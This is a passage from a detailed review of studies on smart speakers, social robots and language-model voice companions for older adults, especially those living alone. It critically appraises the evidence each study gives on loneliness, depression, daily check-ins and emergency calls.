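The gap was widest among people with a history of anxiety (-3.72). By chance, this history was more common in the control group (41%) than in the speaker group (27%), and the full adjustment did not account for it.

### When people have to ask

IVAM-ED provided help on a schedule, but most smart speaker owners have to ask for it. So did the residents in *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being* (McCloud, Perez and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave speakers to 39 people aged 64 to 82 who lived alone in subsidized housing in southern Georgia, in the United States. Most had incomes under $15,000 a year, and 17 had no internet connection at home until the researchers helped them get one. Over three months, staff phoned the residents every week, ran three workshops and sent newsletters suggesting things to ask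 the speaker.

By the end, 15 residents said they used the speaker daily and another 15 several times a week, and 28 chose to keep it. Of the 38 who answered a question about activities, all had asked for the weather, 34 had played music, 21 had used it for health, 17 for news and 17 for conversation.

Residents valued the speaker most for keeping them oriented. Of the 39 residents, 24 agreed that it helped them keep track of the day or time, 17 that it reconnected them with interests such as music or history, and 15 that it helped with appointments. Only 9 said that it made them feel less lonely, while 8 disagreed and most of the others were neutral. Residents gave these opinions at the end of the study, after receiving the speaker as a gift, and there was no control group. McCloud and colleagues also asked about loneliness and well-being before and after, but they do not report how the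 scores changed.

Health was the weakest area. Although 21 people had used the speaker for it, only 9 agreed that it had helped with their health or nutrition. The newsletters had encouraged questions such as how many calories a food contains, but the answers were not always useful. Many residents also had trouble wording their requests at first. These problems may be why scheduled messages worked better in Brazil, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

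The effect of music is harder to judge because none of the studies here compared a group that had music with a group that had the same speaker without it. Music was the second most common use, and a favourite song could plausibly lift someone's mood.

Shade, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a structured day more directly in *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*. They recruited 50 people, with an average age of 79, who lived alone and had chronic pain in their muscles, bones or joints. Participants were asked to say "Alexa, start my routine" every morning and evening for 12 weeks, which started a sequence such as a meditation, a game, music and a joke. Half had a standard version, and the rest had one that used their name and matched their tastes.

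On average, people started 74% of the morning routines and 62% of the evening ones. The personalized group started more routines overall (75% versus 60%), and outgoing people started more than shy ones. Most participants were therefore willing to make the device part of their day, at least for three months.

It is less clear whether the routine helped them. In *INTERACTIVE VOICE ASSISTANT ROUTINES*, an earlier report on 37 participants, Shade, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that the average pain rating fell from 3.60 to 3.19. They call the fall significant, but the published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.07 when the test allows for change in either direction. The personalized group had started about three times as many morning routines as the standard group, but its pain fell no further. If the routines themselves were relieving pain, the group that did more of them would probably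 have improved more.

Landucci and colleagues ran a larger test of help on request, with 269 people aged 60 or over who had chronic pain and at least three other long-term conditions. About 60% lived alone. One group received a Google Nest Hub Max, a smart speaker with a screen, on which they could use ElderTree, a programme with lessons on pain, exercise videos and discussions with other members. A second group had ElderTree on a laptop, and a third did not have it.

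Over eight months, neither the smart display nor the laptop version of ElderTree made a detectable difference to pain, quality of life or loneliness. People used the smart display less than the laptop, on 19 days compared with 28 in the first four months and 10 compared with 17 in the next four. The display's dictation worked badly, which made the discussions hard to join, and some people had connection problems.

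Landucci and colleagues aimed for enough participants to detect an effect of about 0.30 between groups. Their trial could have missed an effect as small as the one on distress in IVAM-ED, so the two trials do not contradict each other. ElderTree was also mainly a course with a discussion forum, which is poorly suited to a device that people talk to. But the trial shows that giving older people with health problems a voice-controlled screen and good material is not enough.

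### Exercise and memory training

Professionals can also use a speaker to deliver a training programme. *Exploring the Feasibility of Digital Voice Assistants* (Glavas, 2024) describes an Australian trial with 50 people aged 50 to 75 who had obesity and type 2 diabetes. Half received an Echo Show that led them through exercises such as chair squats and wall push-ups. They had two 20- to 30-minute sessions a week at first and four by the end. After each exercise, the device asked whether they had done it and how hard it felt. A professional reviewed the answers every week and adjusted the plan. The control group received weekly emails about diet and exercise.

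The exercise group started 761 of its 900 assigned sessions (85%), though individuals ranged from 8% to 167% of their assigned number. After 12 weeks, the group sat for 67 fewer minutes a day than the control group (95% CI -113 to -21), as measured by wrist movement sensors.

The exercises cannot account for the whole difference in sitting time, since even four half-hour sessions a week come to only 17 minutes a day. The exercise group may have become more active in general, but roughly half of the gap came from the control group, who had no device. Their average sitting time rose by 31 minutes a day, while the exercise group's fell by 27.

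The extra activity did not detectably improve quality of life or diabetes self-care. The trial was small, and its participants were already doing fairly well. Half still had jobs, and none reported depression or anxiety at the start, so their mood had little room to improve. An earlier pilot of the same approach did involve people living alone. Jansons, Fyfe and colleagues (2022) interviewed its 15 participants for *Barriers and enablers for older adults*. According to Glavas, the participants completed 15% more sessions than they had been set, but the pilot had no control group.

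In South Korea, SK Telecom has used its NUGU speaker for memory training. The programme uses spoken quizzes to teach ways of remembering, such as linking words into a story. *Efficacy of Smart Speaker–Based Metamemory Training in Older Adults* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a study by Seoul National University and the company, tested it with people over 60 who had normal cognitive function. The training group was to do three 15-minute sessions a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, a total of 30 hours. The Nebraska participants spent far less time talking to their Echos.

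The trained group improved on four of the five memory and language measures, while the control group hardly changed. For example, the number of words the trained group could recall after a delay rose from 12.2 to 15.3 out of 24, and its score for naming words quickly rose from 15.8 to 18.9.

The study's design may exaggerate these gains. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the trained group started with lower scores on every test. In word naming, it gained 3.1 points but finished only 1.3 points ahead of the control group. Kim and colleagues also left out six people who had done less than 80% of the training, for reasons such as illness and hospital stays, so the comparison favoured those who had stayed well. The control group did nothing in place of the training, so any regular mental activity might have had the same effect.

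Kim and colleagues did not test whether people managed better at home. Remembering more words from a list does not show that someone will remember everyday tasks, such as turning off the stove. A 2021 news report by Cho, *SKT 'Dunoe Toktok' Dementia Prevention Effect... Elderly Long-Term Memory Improves by 13%*, relays the research team's much stronger claim that the training could cut the rate of new dementia cases by more than 30%. This assumes that the training works as well as face-to-face courses, and an eight-week study of healthy people cannot show an effect on dementia. At the time, SK Telecom was already providing the training to about 8,000 vulnerable older people through local governments.

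### Dressing, cooking and managing medicines

Whether an older person can go on living alone often depends on managing everyday tasks, but few studies of smart speakers measure this ability. In *Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device*, Nunez, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured it in 52 people in Houston who had cognitive impairment, rarely left home and had just signed up for Meals on Wheels, a charity that delivers food. Participants received only the meals for six weeks, then also had an Echo Show for another twelve. At each of four visits, the researchers counted the tasks participants could do without help, from bathing and dressing to preparing food and taking medicines.

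People could do more after the first six weeks, before any device had arrived, and adding the Echo Show brought no further gain. If the researchers had installed it on the first day, they would probably have credited it with the whole improvement. The meals may have helped, though they seem unlikely to have made bathing easier. Another possible explanation is that a doctor carried out the first assessment and other trained staff, who may have judged people's abilities differently, carried out the later ones.

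Depression followed a different pattern. The average score on a 60-point scale fell from 16.7 to 13.9 with meals alone, then to 9.2 after six weeks with the Echo Show, but rose to 12.8 in the last six weeks. In that last phase, the device asked the questions about health, mood and meals that a staff member had previously asked by phone twice a week. Scores may have risen because the novelty wore off, or because people missed the calls. Only 34 of the 52 participants completed all the phases.

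Huisingh-Scheetz, Nicholson and colleagues (2020) tried a 12-week exercise programme with ten pairs of older adults and caregivers in *EngAGE via Alexa for Older Adults and Caregivers*. The older adults became 2.3 seconds faster at standing up from a chair five times, an ability that matters for getting out of bed or off the toilet, but their grip did not improve significantly. The study had only ten pairs and no control group, so practice at the test could explain the faster times.

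The larger trials provide little evidence about everyday tasks. The quality-of-life questionnaire in IVAM-ED includes physical functioning, but Matzenbacher and colleagues report only an average across its eight areas. Their self-care score concerns diabetes care and is self-reported. Glavas used a general health questionnaire with a single question about washing and dressing, and Kim and colleagues tested no everyday tasks.

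Smart speakers seem best suited to helping people manage their medicines, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults*, a 2026 review, mentions reductions of up to 31% in missed doses. However, it groups spoken reminders with automatic pill dispensers and other tools, so smart speakers may account for little of the reduction. IVAM-ED's outcomes did not include tablet counts or pharmacy records, either of which could have measured the effect. None of these studies lasted longer than eight months, which is too short to learn whether a speaker helps people stay in their own homes for longer.

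## Links to family, care staff and human operators

A smart speaker can also connect its owner with other people. It can call a daughter, alert a clinic when the owner stops answering, or read out a message that an operator has just typed. In these cases, most of the benefit should come from the person at the other end.

Loneliness questionnaires are better suited to measuring the effect of contact with other people through a voice assistant than the effect of the device's own company, since they should pick up a change such as a new weekly conversation with a grandson. However, some older adults have no family to call. Jo's *AI Speaker Calls 119 After Hearing "Aria! Help Me"* reports a survey of 670 older South Koreans who lived alone and used SK Telecom's NUGU speaker. Of these, 22.6% had no contact with their families, so the speaker would have to link them to a care worker, a neighbour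 or a paid stranger instead.

### A daily check-in, step by step

The public health centre in PyeongChang, a rural county in South Korea, ran a six-month programme in which NUGU speakers connected older people with its staff. Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, describe how a check-in worked:

1. Health centre staff visited the home, installed the speaker and Wi-Fi, and showed the person how to use them.
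2. Each day, at a time the person had chosen, the speaker played a simple question about how they were, along with some health advice.
3. If the person answered, the speaker gave a suitable reply and the software logged a response. The person could also ask it to phone a caregiver or the health centre.
4. If the person did not answer, the software logged that too. After three days of silence (a default that people could change), it flagged the case for staff.
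5. During working hours, a member of staff reviewed the case and phoned the person or their caregiver.

Suppose a woman answers on Tuesday morning and falls ill that night. She misses the questions on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the flag appears after the office has closed for the weekend, nobody phones until Monday, six days after her last answer. That delay is far too long for a fall, though the system might still identify someone who is gradually withdrawing or neglecting themselves.

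The flag is also triggered only when someone doesn't respond, so it misses a person who tells the speaker every morning that she feels dreadful. The programme partly covered this with five automated phone calls over the six months. Software sorted people's answers about their health into positive and negative, and staff looked at the results once a month.

In an emergency, users could reach someone faster by saying "Help me", which connected them to a control centre that a private security company staffed day and night.

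Smartphones, like smart speakers, can be used to notice when someone has gone quiet. The city of Chungju was due to start a service in September 2026 that uses the person's smartphone and needs no equipment in the home, according to So (2026), in *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스*. If the phone goes unused for a long time, the software sends a message, and staff can then call the person or send emergency help.

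### What changed in PyeongChang

The PyeongChang study followed 100 people with an average age of 76.5, of whom 84 were women and 66 lived alone. They were mildly frail or close to it. Another 456 people on the researchers' list refused or did not qualify. The study had no control group. Ninety-six people finished, and the typical participant used the speaker on 184 of 214 days, about 2.4 times a day.

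| Outcome | Before | After | Change (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver burden (0 to 88) | 17.1 | 16.2 | -1.0 (-2.17 to 0.24) |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 5.68 | 4.02 | -1.66 (-2.41 to -0.90) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 2.97 | 2.18 | -0.79 (about -1.4 to -0.2) |
| Quality of life (K-CASP-19, 0 to 57, higher is better) | 27.3 | 28.8 | 1.53 (0.01 to 3.05) |

The interval for anxiety is recalculated from the p-value of 0.008 because the published interval, -1.37 to -0.81, doesn't contain the change itself and so can't be right.

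The main outcome, the burden on the relatives who looked after the participants, did not change significantly. It had little room to fall, since a score of up to 20 counts as little or no burden. Jang and colleagues point instead to one of the 22 questions, which asks whether the older person seems to expect care from the relative as if there were nobody else to depend on. The average answer fell by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.003).

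That is the change one would hope for if families felt that the health centre was now sharing the work. But if the 22 questions are treated as independent, there is about a 6% chance that at least one would show a p-value this low by luck. The result is worth testing in another study and shouldn't carry much weight until then.

Depression fell by about a third of a standard deviation, from an average starting score well below the usual cut-off of 10. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they can't say the programme caused the improvement. Scores in this group may also have changed without the programme. The researchers selected people whose earlier records put them at 4 or 5 on the Clinical Frailty Scale, where higher means frailer, but the average at the start of the programme was only about 3.5, so participants apparently looked healthier before the speakers could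 have had any effect.

Even if the programme did lift people's mood, it is hard to say which part did so. Participants received a home visit, a speaker that played music and news, a daily question, automated phone calls and face-to-face assessments by nurses. The study recorded how often they used the speaker but not how often staff rang them. Since most people used it on most days, three silent days in a row, and therefore follow-up calls, were probably uncommon. Perhaps just knowing that somebody would notice their silence helped, but the study did not measure loneliness or this kind of reassurance.

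One of the six authors works for SK Telecom, which makes the speaker and the automated calling system. According to the paper, this author took part in a personal capacity and the company had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Still, SK Telecom has a commercial interest in the result, and an independent study with a control group would be more convincing.

### Calls for help

During the PyeongChang study, the "Help me" function went off three times. All three were false alarms that occurred because the software misinterpreted what people had said.

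SK Telecom (2020) reported on a much larger programme, its AI Care service. Starting in April 2019, the company worked with local governments to put NUGU speakers in the homes of about 3,200 older people living alone. Between May 2019 and April 2020, users called for help 328 times. Staff confirmed 23 of these calls as emergencies, such as chest pain, breathing difficulty or an injury, and those users received immediate medical help.

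For every real emergency, somebody had to check about 13 other calls. Jo reports that a care centre took the calls by day and the security company ADT Caps took them at night. Asia Economy's *ADT 24-Hour Care Feature Added* describes a related SK Telecom service in which the control centre phones the customer back before asking the ambulance service or the police for help, so a false alarm usually leads to a phone call rather than an ambulance trip.

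These figures help to explain why PyeongChang had no real emergencies. At SK Telecom's rate, 100 people over seven months would have about 0.4 emergencies and five or six other calls. The researchers would have needed several hundred people to expect even one or two rescues. (The true rates were probably somewhat higher, because the number of SK Telecom's users was growing during the year.)

The service had grown to about 17,000 users by May 2023, according to Asia Economy's *"Save Aria" SKT Surpasses 500 Emergency Care Rescue Cases*. They had made some 6,000 calls, more than 500 of which had led to a rescue. Three-quarters of the calls came between evening and early morning, when care staff are off duty and it is hard to reach anyone else. One caller, an 83-year-old woman in Changwon, shouted to the speaker after falling at home. An ambulance took her to hospital, where a scan showed a fractured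 vertebra that needed surgery.

A device that responds to a shout could matter a great deal to someone lying on the floor out of reach of a telephone. But the number of rescues is not the number of lives saved, because some callers could have used a phone, and others might have had a visitor that day or worn an alarm pendant. All the published totals come from the company, and none includes a comparison with similar people who had no speaker.

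Emergencies are also rare, and going by the first-year figures, fewer than 1% of users will be rescued in a given year. If the function improves the other users' well-being, it must do so by making them feel safer, but neither SK Telecom nor the PyeongChang researchers report measuring this.

SK Telecom's speaker software also looks for expressions of isolation or depression in what users say and refers those users to visiting nurses or counsellors. Asia Economy reported about 800 counselling sessions over three years. With 17,000 users, that is roughly one session for every 21 people, so few of them were connected with a person this way.

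### Why programme figures are not estimates of effect

South Korean authorities have a pressing reason to buy such devices because more than 3,920 people there died alone in 2024 and lay undiscovered for a long time, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). About 14,500 Hyodol dolls are in use in the country. Welfare workers receive recordings of users' answers about sleep, mood, meals and pain if the users consent. In November 2026 the security company KT Telecop took over a health ministry emergency service that covers about 100,000 households of older people living alone, disabled people and others, according to Edaily's *KT텔레캅, 769억 규모 사업 수주* (2026).

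Many of the claims that these devices improve well-being come from the bodies that run the programmes. For example, South Jeolla Province in South Korea gave robot dogs to 100 older people living alone in rental housing in Mokpo. The robots talked, played music and reminded people about meals and medicines, and caregivers could follow each person's health and mood through an app. *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly* (Kim Kyung-min, 2026) reports the province's results. The average score on a depression scale for older people fell by 63%, from 7.34 to 2.74, and 32 of the 33 participants at risk of depression returned to the normal range.

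The 63% fall in scores may include changes that would have happened without the robots. In the Houston study by Nunez and colleagues, for example, most of the overall fall in depression came before the Echo Show arrived. To estimate the robots' effect, the province would have needed to compare recipients with similar people who did not receive a robot, and the published accounts mention no such group.

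*Jeonnam Province, the Only in the Nation to Use AI Companion Dogs* (Hwang, 2025) reports that the Jeonnam project set out to find isolated people who had trouble going out. Some of them will have joined at a bad time, such as after an illness or a bereavement, and would have felt better some months later anyway.

The published results also do not include how many of the 100 people took the depression test twice. If all 100 took the first test and 20 people with an average score of 12 then dropped out, the average would fall from 7.34 to about 6.2 without any change in anybody's mood.

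Percentages make small changes in well-being look larger. In PyeongChang, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell from 5.68 to 4.02. This is a 29% reduction, but it amounts to 1.66 points on a 27-point scale, among people who mostly were not depressed. Jo reports that in the SK Telecom survey, loneliness fell by 4% and happiness rose by 7%. Without the scale and the spread of the scores, these percentages can't be compared with other results.

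The people who measured the results also had a stake in them. The province ran the project with the manufacturer, Hyodol, as a partner, and after the results it won a place in another government programme to extend the robots to its islands. Asia Economy's *Companion AI Health Robot 'Hanami' Contributes to Improving Quality of Life* reports that Hanam City likewise credits its own care robot with easing depression, based on a survey of 60 users.

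The robot dogs may still have helped. People used them an average of 54 times a day, compared with 2.4 for the speakers in PyeongChang, so they evidently liked the robots or at least found them hard to ignore. The share who said they took their medicines on time rose from 20% to 80%, and even if half of that rise came from people giving polite answers, the rest would be worth having. But the programme can't show how much of the improvement was due to the robots.

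### A robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial in and around Tokyo. Participants were aged 65 or over, lived alone and scored at least 6 out of 12 on the 3-item UCLA loneliness scale. For four weeks, 36 people had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo, while 37 were in a control group and could have the robot afterwards. The 68 who completed both questionnaires had an average age of 82, and 64 were women.

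Unlike a typical smart speaker, the BOCCO emo robot relied on human operators for conversation. When someone told it about her day, the robot sent her voice message to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to speak aloud. Operators worked in shifts, so a reply was available at any hour, though from a different person each time. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to read out. Only the reminders and the opening messages each morning and evening, such as quizzes, were automatic.

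Loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale (20 to 80) fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% CI 0.4 to 5.9) is equivalent to about three of the twenty answers changing by one step. Positive mood on the 25-point WHO-5 scale also improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group than in the control group (95% CI 0.1 to 3.7).

When planning the trial, the researchers took a difference of 7 points as meaningful, a figure from an earlier trial of Paro, another social robot, in rest homes and hospitals. The difference in Tokyo was less than half as large, and its whole confidence interval lies below 7. Dividing it by the spread of the starting scores gives a standardized effect of about 0.28, close to the 0.26 for mental distress in the Brazilian IVAM-ED trial.

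Murayama and Takase suggest that the effect was smaller because Japanese people tend to suppress negative feelings, or because people living at home respond differently from care home residents. Both explanations could be true, but the trial can't test either because it took place in one country and included no care home residents. The earlier figure may also have been too high.

The robot group started out 1.9 points lonelier, so its members may have had more room to improve, but this probably explains very little of the 3.1-point gap. Judging from the published figures, people's scores were fairly stable over the four weeks, and adjusting for the starting difference would reduce the gap by only about 0.3 points.

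Gratitude is harder to rule out as an explanation. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the control group received nothing. SECOM, the security company that helped provide the service, also funded the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots. Participants did fill these in by themselves, and the instructions asked them to be honest. But the result only just excludes zero, so a few generous answers could still account for it.

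The trial is nevertheless the best evidence so far that a device in the home can make lonely people who live alone a little less lonely. But it tested contact with human operators through a device, which an Echo Dot does not provide. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, or about 154 over the four weeks. For the 34 people who finished, that comes to as many as 5,200 replies, and operators also had to be on duty at night.

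Murayama and Takase argue that the findings probably apply to other robots, including fully automatic ones, because users of those robots have described similar experiences. This is a weak argument, since they also report that participants found the conversations authentic because people had written them. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical but that talking to BOCCO was like talking to a person. To find out how much the operators contributed, researchers would need a third group that either had the same robot with automatic replies or received a daily phone call instead.

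Depression did not differ significantly between the groups (-1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 24, 95% CI -3.3 to 0.7). Neither did contact with friends, neighbours and relatives, which stayed at about 37 occasions a month in both. The estimated difference in contact was 0.1 occasions a month (95% CI -7.6 to 7.8), so the trial could have missed a rise or fall of a fifth. There was no sign that the robot increased or replaced time with other people. If loneliness fell, conversation with the operators is the most likely reason.

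### Calling people one already knows

Most owners of smart speakers have no operators to talk to, but they can use the device to call friends and family. Jones and colleagues made calls to existing contacts part of the daily routine in their 2024 comparison of the Echo Dot and the Echo Show. Loneliness fell more in the group with screens. The researchers also measured perceived social support by asking participants to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning that they felt more supported.

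Support rose by a median of 0.76 among the 16 people with an Echo Show and 0.25 among the 18 with an Echo Dot. Across all 34, people whose support rose more tended to become less lonely (rank correlation -0.39). Jones and colleagues conclude that the increase in support reduced loneliness.

The evidence for this is weak. Within each group, the link between support and loneliness was not statistically significant. Some of the overall link could be due to the Echo Show group improving on both questionnaires. People in a better mood at the second survey might also have answered more positively about both their friends and their loneliness.

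The device logs had a category for phone calls, but the article does not compare people who called often with people who rarely did. That comparison could have settled part of the question. Music was the most common activity.

The article's figures for support are also inconsistent. Average support was 5.44 before the study and 5.65 after it, a rise of 0.21, but the article elsewhere gives an average individual rise of 0.46. The two rises should be identical for the same 34 people, so at least one is wrong.

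### Neighbours and housing staff

People may also meet through learning to use the same device. *Reducing Social Isolation in Affordable Senior Housing using Voice Assistant Technology* (Elza, Barton and colleagues) describes an AARP Foundation pilot of voice assistants in five low-income housing communities for people aged 50 and over in Baltimore and Washington, D.C. Residents trained one another, and the organisers gave staff software for sending announcements to the speakers.

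Of the 189 people surveyed, only 59 answered both the first and the last survey. More than half of these had a social interaction score that was "higher or equal" at the end, and the same was true of their sense of support. This is almost no evidence of improvement, because it counts people whose scores did not change as successes. If one person in five had the same score twice and the rest were equally likely to go up or down, about 60% would have been higher or equal. Elza and colleagues also say that participants "overwhelmingly" became less lonely, but they give no figure.

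The anecdotes are more informative. Residents who had never spoken to one another met at the training sessions, and some kept gathering afterwards to play games and share music. A weekly class in almost anything might have had the same result. If so, the smart speaker helped by giving people a reason to come, and that benefit would be lost if a housing provider only posted a device to each flat.

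One member of staff was pleased that she no longer had to deliver notices to every apartment and that residents with an Echo Dot were coming to her less often. This helps a busy office, but it could be a loss for a resident who came partly to chat.

*Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents* describes discussion groups with 29 people living alone in affordable housing in Richmond, Virginia. Their average age was 70. Thirteen already used an Echo Dot, and nine counted as lonely on the 3-item UCLA scale. When the researchers asked for ideas, 24 residents offered 153, including 41 about help with daily tasks, 34 about health and safety, 26 about socializing with other people and 9 about Alexa as a companion.

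Checking in mattered most to the residents, who saw it as both company and safety. People living alone worry about falling ill without anyone knowing, and a friendly neighbour might notice. In one scenario the researchers wrote with the residents, the housing manager sends a message through the speaker asking whether the resident is all right, and someone comes to the apartment if there is no reply within 24 hours. This response is much faster than the PyeongChang system's. In another scenario, a man who has not seen his neighbour for two weeks asks Alexa to connect him to her.

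The residents also wanted limits on these links. They disliked the thought of neighbours or managers checking on them at any time, and one group called the technology "too Orwellian". In response, the researchers added a do-not-disturb setting, lists of approved contacts and a choice of how often to receive check-ins. They also changed what the manager would learn, so that if a resident said she was fine but had a bad cold, Alexa would report only that she was fine.

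Residents were most sceptical of features that would detect low mood from data on their movements, though they accepted a prompt to ring a friend. Several feared the technology might replace human contact and asked for safeguards against that.

The researchers explored this only through stories and role-play and have not yet reported a working version, so it is unknown how many residents would sign up or whether managers would visit within a day. The PyeongChang programme relied on public health centre staff, and the Tokyo trial on operators working round the clock. A housing manager with a hundred tenants and no extra pay may find it harder to keep a promise to visit within a day.

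## Open conversation with assistants built on large language models

The robot in the Tokyo trial by Murayama and Takase could respond to whatever people told it because trained operators wrote its replies, and some of them had to work at night. An assistant built on a large language model can reply at any hour, to thousands of people at once. It might do nearly as much good for far less money if the Tokyo participants became less lonely because the replies fitted what they had said, but it might do very little if it mattered to them that a person had written the words.

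Most studies of older people using assistants built on large language models have been small and had no comparison group. The evidence below comes from a phone app, automated calls, care-home pilots and a tabletop robot. None of these studies tested Alexa+ or Google's Gemini on a home speaker, and no study of Alexa+ with older users seems to have come out yet.

### What a conversation adds

A command-based assistant usually stops after one reply, though that reply may not help. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, describe a user who told a Google speaker about a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. The speaker answered, "I don't know how to help with that". An assistant built on a large language model can suggest a gift, ask how the couple met and respond to the answer. If it stores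 what people say, it can also bring up the 50th anniversary a year later.

*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion for reminiscing that carries memories over from one conversation to the next. After one session with it, twenty older adults reported a better mood and a stronger sense of connection than before. One felt transported back to childhood baseball games and bicycle rides. However, talking about happy memories would probably cheer most people up, even if the companion didn't remember them in later conversations.

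The participants also worried about what the companion should remember, who else might have access to that information, and what would happen to it after they died. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were frustrated when assistants remembered things incorrectly, and became more anxious about privacy when they heard their own words repeated exactly.

Command-based speakers can speak first, but only from a script, whereas an assistant with a memory can ask how yesterday's hospital appointment went. However, the design study *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites older people who found companions that start conversations rude, intrusive or patronizing, or felt that these companions threatened their independence.

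Zubatiy and colleagues are putting Echo Dots in the apartments of older people who live independently within an assisted living community. The speakers run an added program, Robin, which uses a language model on the researchers' own servers instead of Amazon's. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident has chosen, and can draw on the resident's hobbies and the community's calendar. The study is at an early stage and has no results on well-being.

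### Why older findings may not apply

Newer assistants could help lonely people more than the studies of command-based speakers suggest. Many of the disappointments in those studies came from conversations that broke off. In the study by Tang and colleagues, for example, one participant wanted to answer a greeting but found that the Echo Dot had stopped listening.

Assistants built on large language models could also turn out to be no better than earlier voice assistants. People mostly asked their speakers for music, the weather and reminders, and a language model adds little to those. Rahman and colleagues cite work on companion robots in which faster replies and more natural speech did not necessarily make the robots better company. A language model can also give a wrong answer fluently, which is worse than failing to answer if the question is about medication.

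The usual measures of success, such as how often people use a device, may also be unreliable for these assistants. In their earlier research, Zubatiy and colleagues gave Google speakers to 26 pairs, each made up of an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and the person who helped look after them, and counted how often they used the device. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and their counts were high because the log included every failed attempt at the same request. In a smaller study of medicine reminders, with seven pairs over 20 weeks, about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. A long conversation with a newer assistant is just as hard to interpret from a log, since it could reflect enjoyment, confusion or a day with little else to do.

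Reviews cannot yet fill the gap in evidence on assistants built on large language models. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of talking robots, speakers and chatbots published up to November 2024. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations on average between the first and last measurements (95% CI 0.18 to 0.52). This estimate comes entirely from older technology. Only one of the 17 studies in the review used a language model, and it had to be left out of the calculation because its group averages were unpublished.

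The more recent Guangzhou survey by Chen and colleagues linked the use of conversational AI for company with lower loneliness. But it counted any AI application that people used for company, to express feelings or for reassurance, so its result is not specific to voice.

### Daily conversations with people living alone

The study closest to this report's question is *Turkish-language Large Language Model-supported Voice Companion for Cognitive Monitoring* (Kilavuz, Akşan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a Turkish-speaking voice assistant on a phone to ten people aged 65 and over who lived alone, and encouraged them to talk to it once a day for 30 days. All ten completed every session, and sessions lasted 18.6 minutes on average. Some of that time went to daily questions testing their memory and orientation.

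Average loneliness on the De Jong Gierveld scale, another standard questionnaire, fell from 8.5 to 5.7 (p = 0.007). The study's summary does not give the scale's range. The usual version runs from 0 to 11, but the ten participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 5.28, which is too large to be possible on that range with an average of 8.5. The study must therefore have used a longer version, probably one that runs from 0 to 22.

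Kilavuz and colleagues report a standardized effect of 0.98. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which makes the effect larger when most people change by similar amounts. Dividing by the spread of the starting scores, as this report does for the other studies, gives 0.53. The Nebraska residents studied by Jones and colleagues improved by a similar amount, about 0.55, with a command-based Echo.

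Thirty sessions of 18.6 minutes come to more than nine hours of talk. Residents in the closely related study by Yan and colleagues interacted with their Echos for an average of 49 minutes over four weeks, about one-eleventh as long, yet the improvement was about the same. The comparison is crude because the countries, scales and participants differ, but it gives no sign that real conversation worked better. The similar results would also fit the possibility that much of the improvement in both studies came from something other than the device, such as taking part in a study.

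Depressive symptoms also fell, from 4.5 to 2.3 on a 15-point scale (p = 0.039). Half of the participants improved by a point or less, and the published quartiles imply that two people accounted for at least two-thirds of the total fall. The conversations may have helped those two a great deal, but one of them might equally have been getting over an illness or a quarrel. There is no way to tell without a control group, and Kilavuz and colleagues present the improvements as exploratory.

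The participants also scored unusually high on a test of thinking and memory, averaging 29.3 out of 30. People with memory problems might well have missed sessions.

### Calls in a familiar voice

*Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) tested weekly phone calls, which need no app or new device. The caller was an AI program that spoke in a copy of a voice the person knew, such as a sister's or a son's. Participants were 65 or over and lived in the community, but the study's summary does not give the number who lived alone. Of the 49 people who enrolled, 36 started the calls. All 36 stayed for the full eight weeks, and together they completed 284 of their 288 calls.

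Loneliness did not change significantly. On a question about isolation, the odds ratio was 0.35, which suggests that people became less likely to report feeling isolated, but the confidence interval (0.11 to 1.07) is compatible with both a large improvement and none. Noufi and Ravi add that without a control group, they could not have attributed a change to the calls.

The completion rate was nearly perfect during the paid part of the study, but few participants called the program afterward. In the following three weeks, when participants could ring it themselves, eight of the 36 made ten calls in total. If all 36 had kept up a weekly call, they would have made 108. This doesn't prove that the other 28 disliked the calls, since answering a phone is easier than deciding to dial, but it does suggest that few people missed the calls enough to make one themselves.

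Participants had more trouble with whose voice the program used than with its manner or memory. Copies of siblings' and adult children's voices seemed to be received best, but only four people heard a sibling's voice, and Noufi and Ravi treat the pattern as just an idea to test in a larger trial. They found it hardest to recruit the people whose voices they would copy. That difficulty would be greatest for those with the fewest relatives and friends, who might find the calls most useful.

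### Pilots in care homes

Two other pilots are less informative about living alone because they mainly involved people in care facilities. Residents can be lonely, but they have neighbours down the corridor and staff who can help when the technology fails.

*Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025), published in the journal JAMDA, tested a telephone companion for four weeks. The researchers approached 33 people and enrolled 28, most of them in nursing or assisted living facilities and some in independent living. Of the 28, 23 completed both assessments.

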